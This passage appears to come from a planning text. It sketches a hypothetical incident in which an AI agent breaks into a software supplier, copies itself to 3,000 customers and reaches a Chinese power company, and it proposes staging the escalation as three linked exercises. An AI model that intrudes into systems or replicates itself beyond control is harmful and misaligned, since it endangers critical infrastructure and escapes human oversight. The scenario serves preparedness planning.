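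An incident can also change type. Suppose an agent breaks into a software supplier, and the supplier's technicians handle it as an intrusion. By the following week, copies of the agent are running at 3,000 of the supplier's customers, and officials are arguing over who gets help first. On day 20, a copy turns up at a Chinese power company, and the Chinese government asks whether the attack was deliberate. Planners could run this as three short exercises with different players, each starting from the previous group's decisions.
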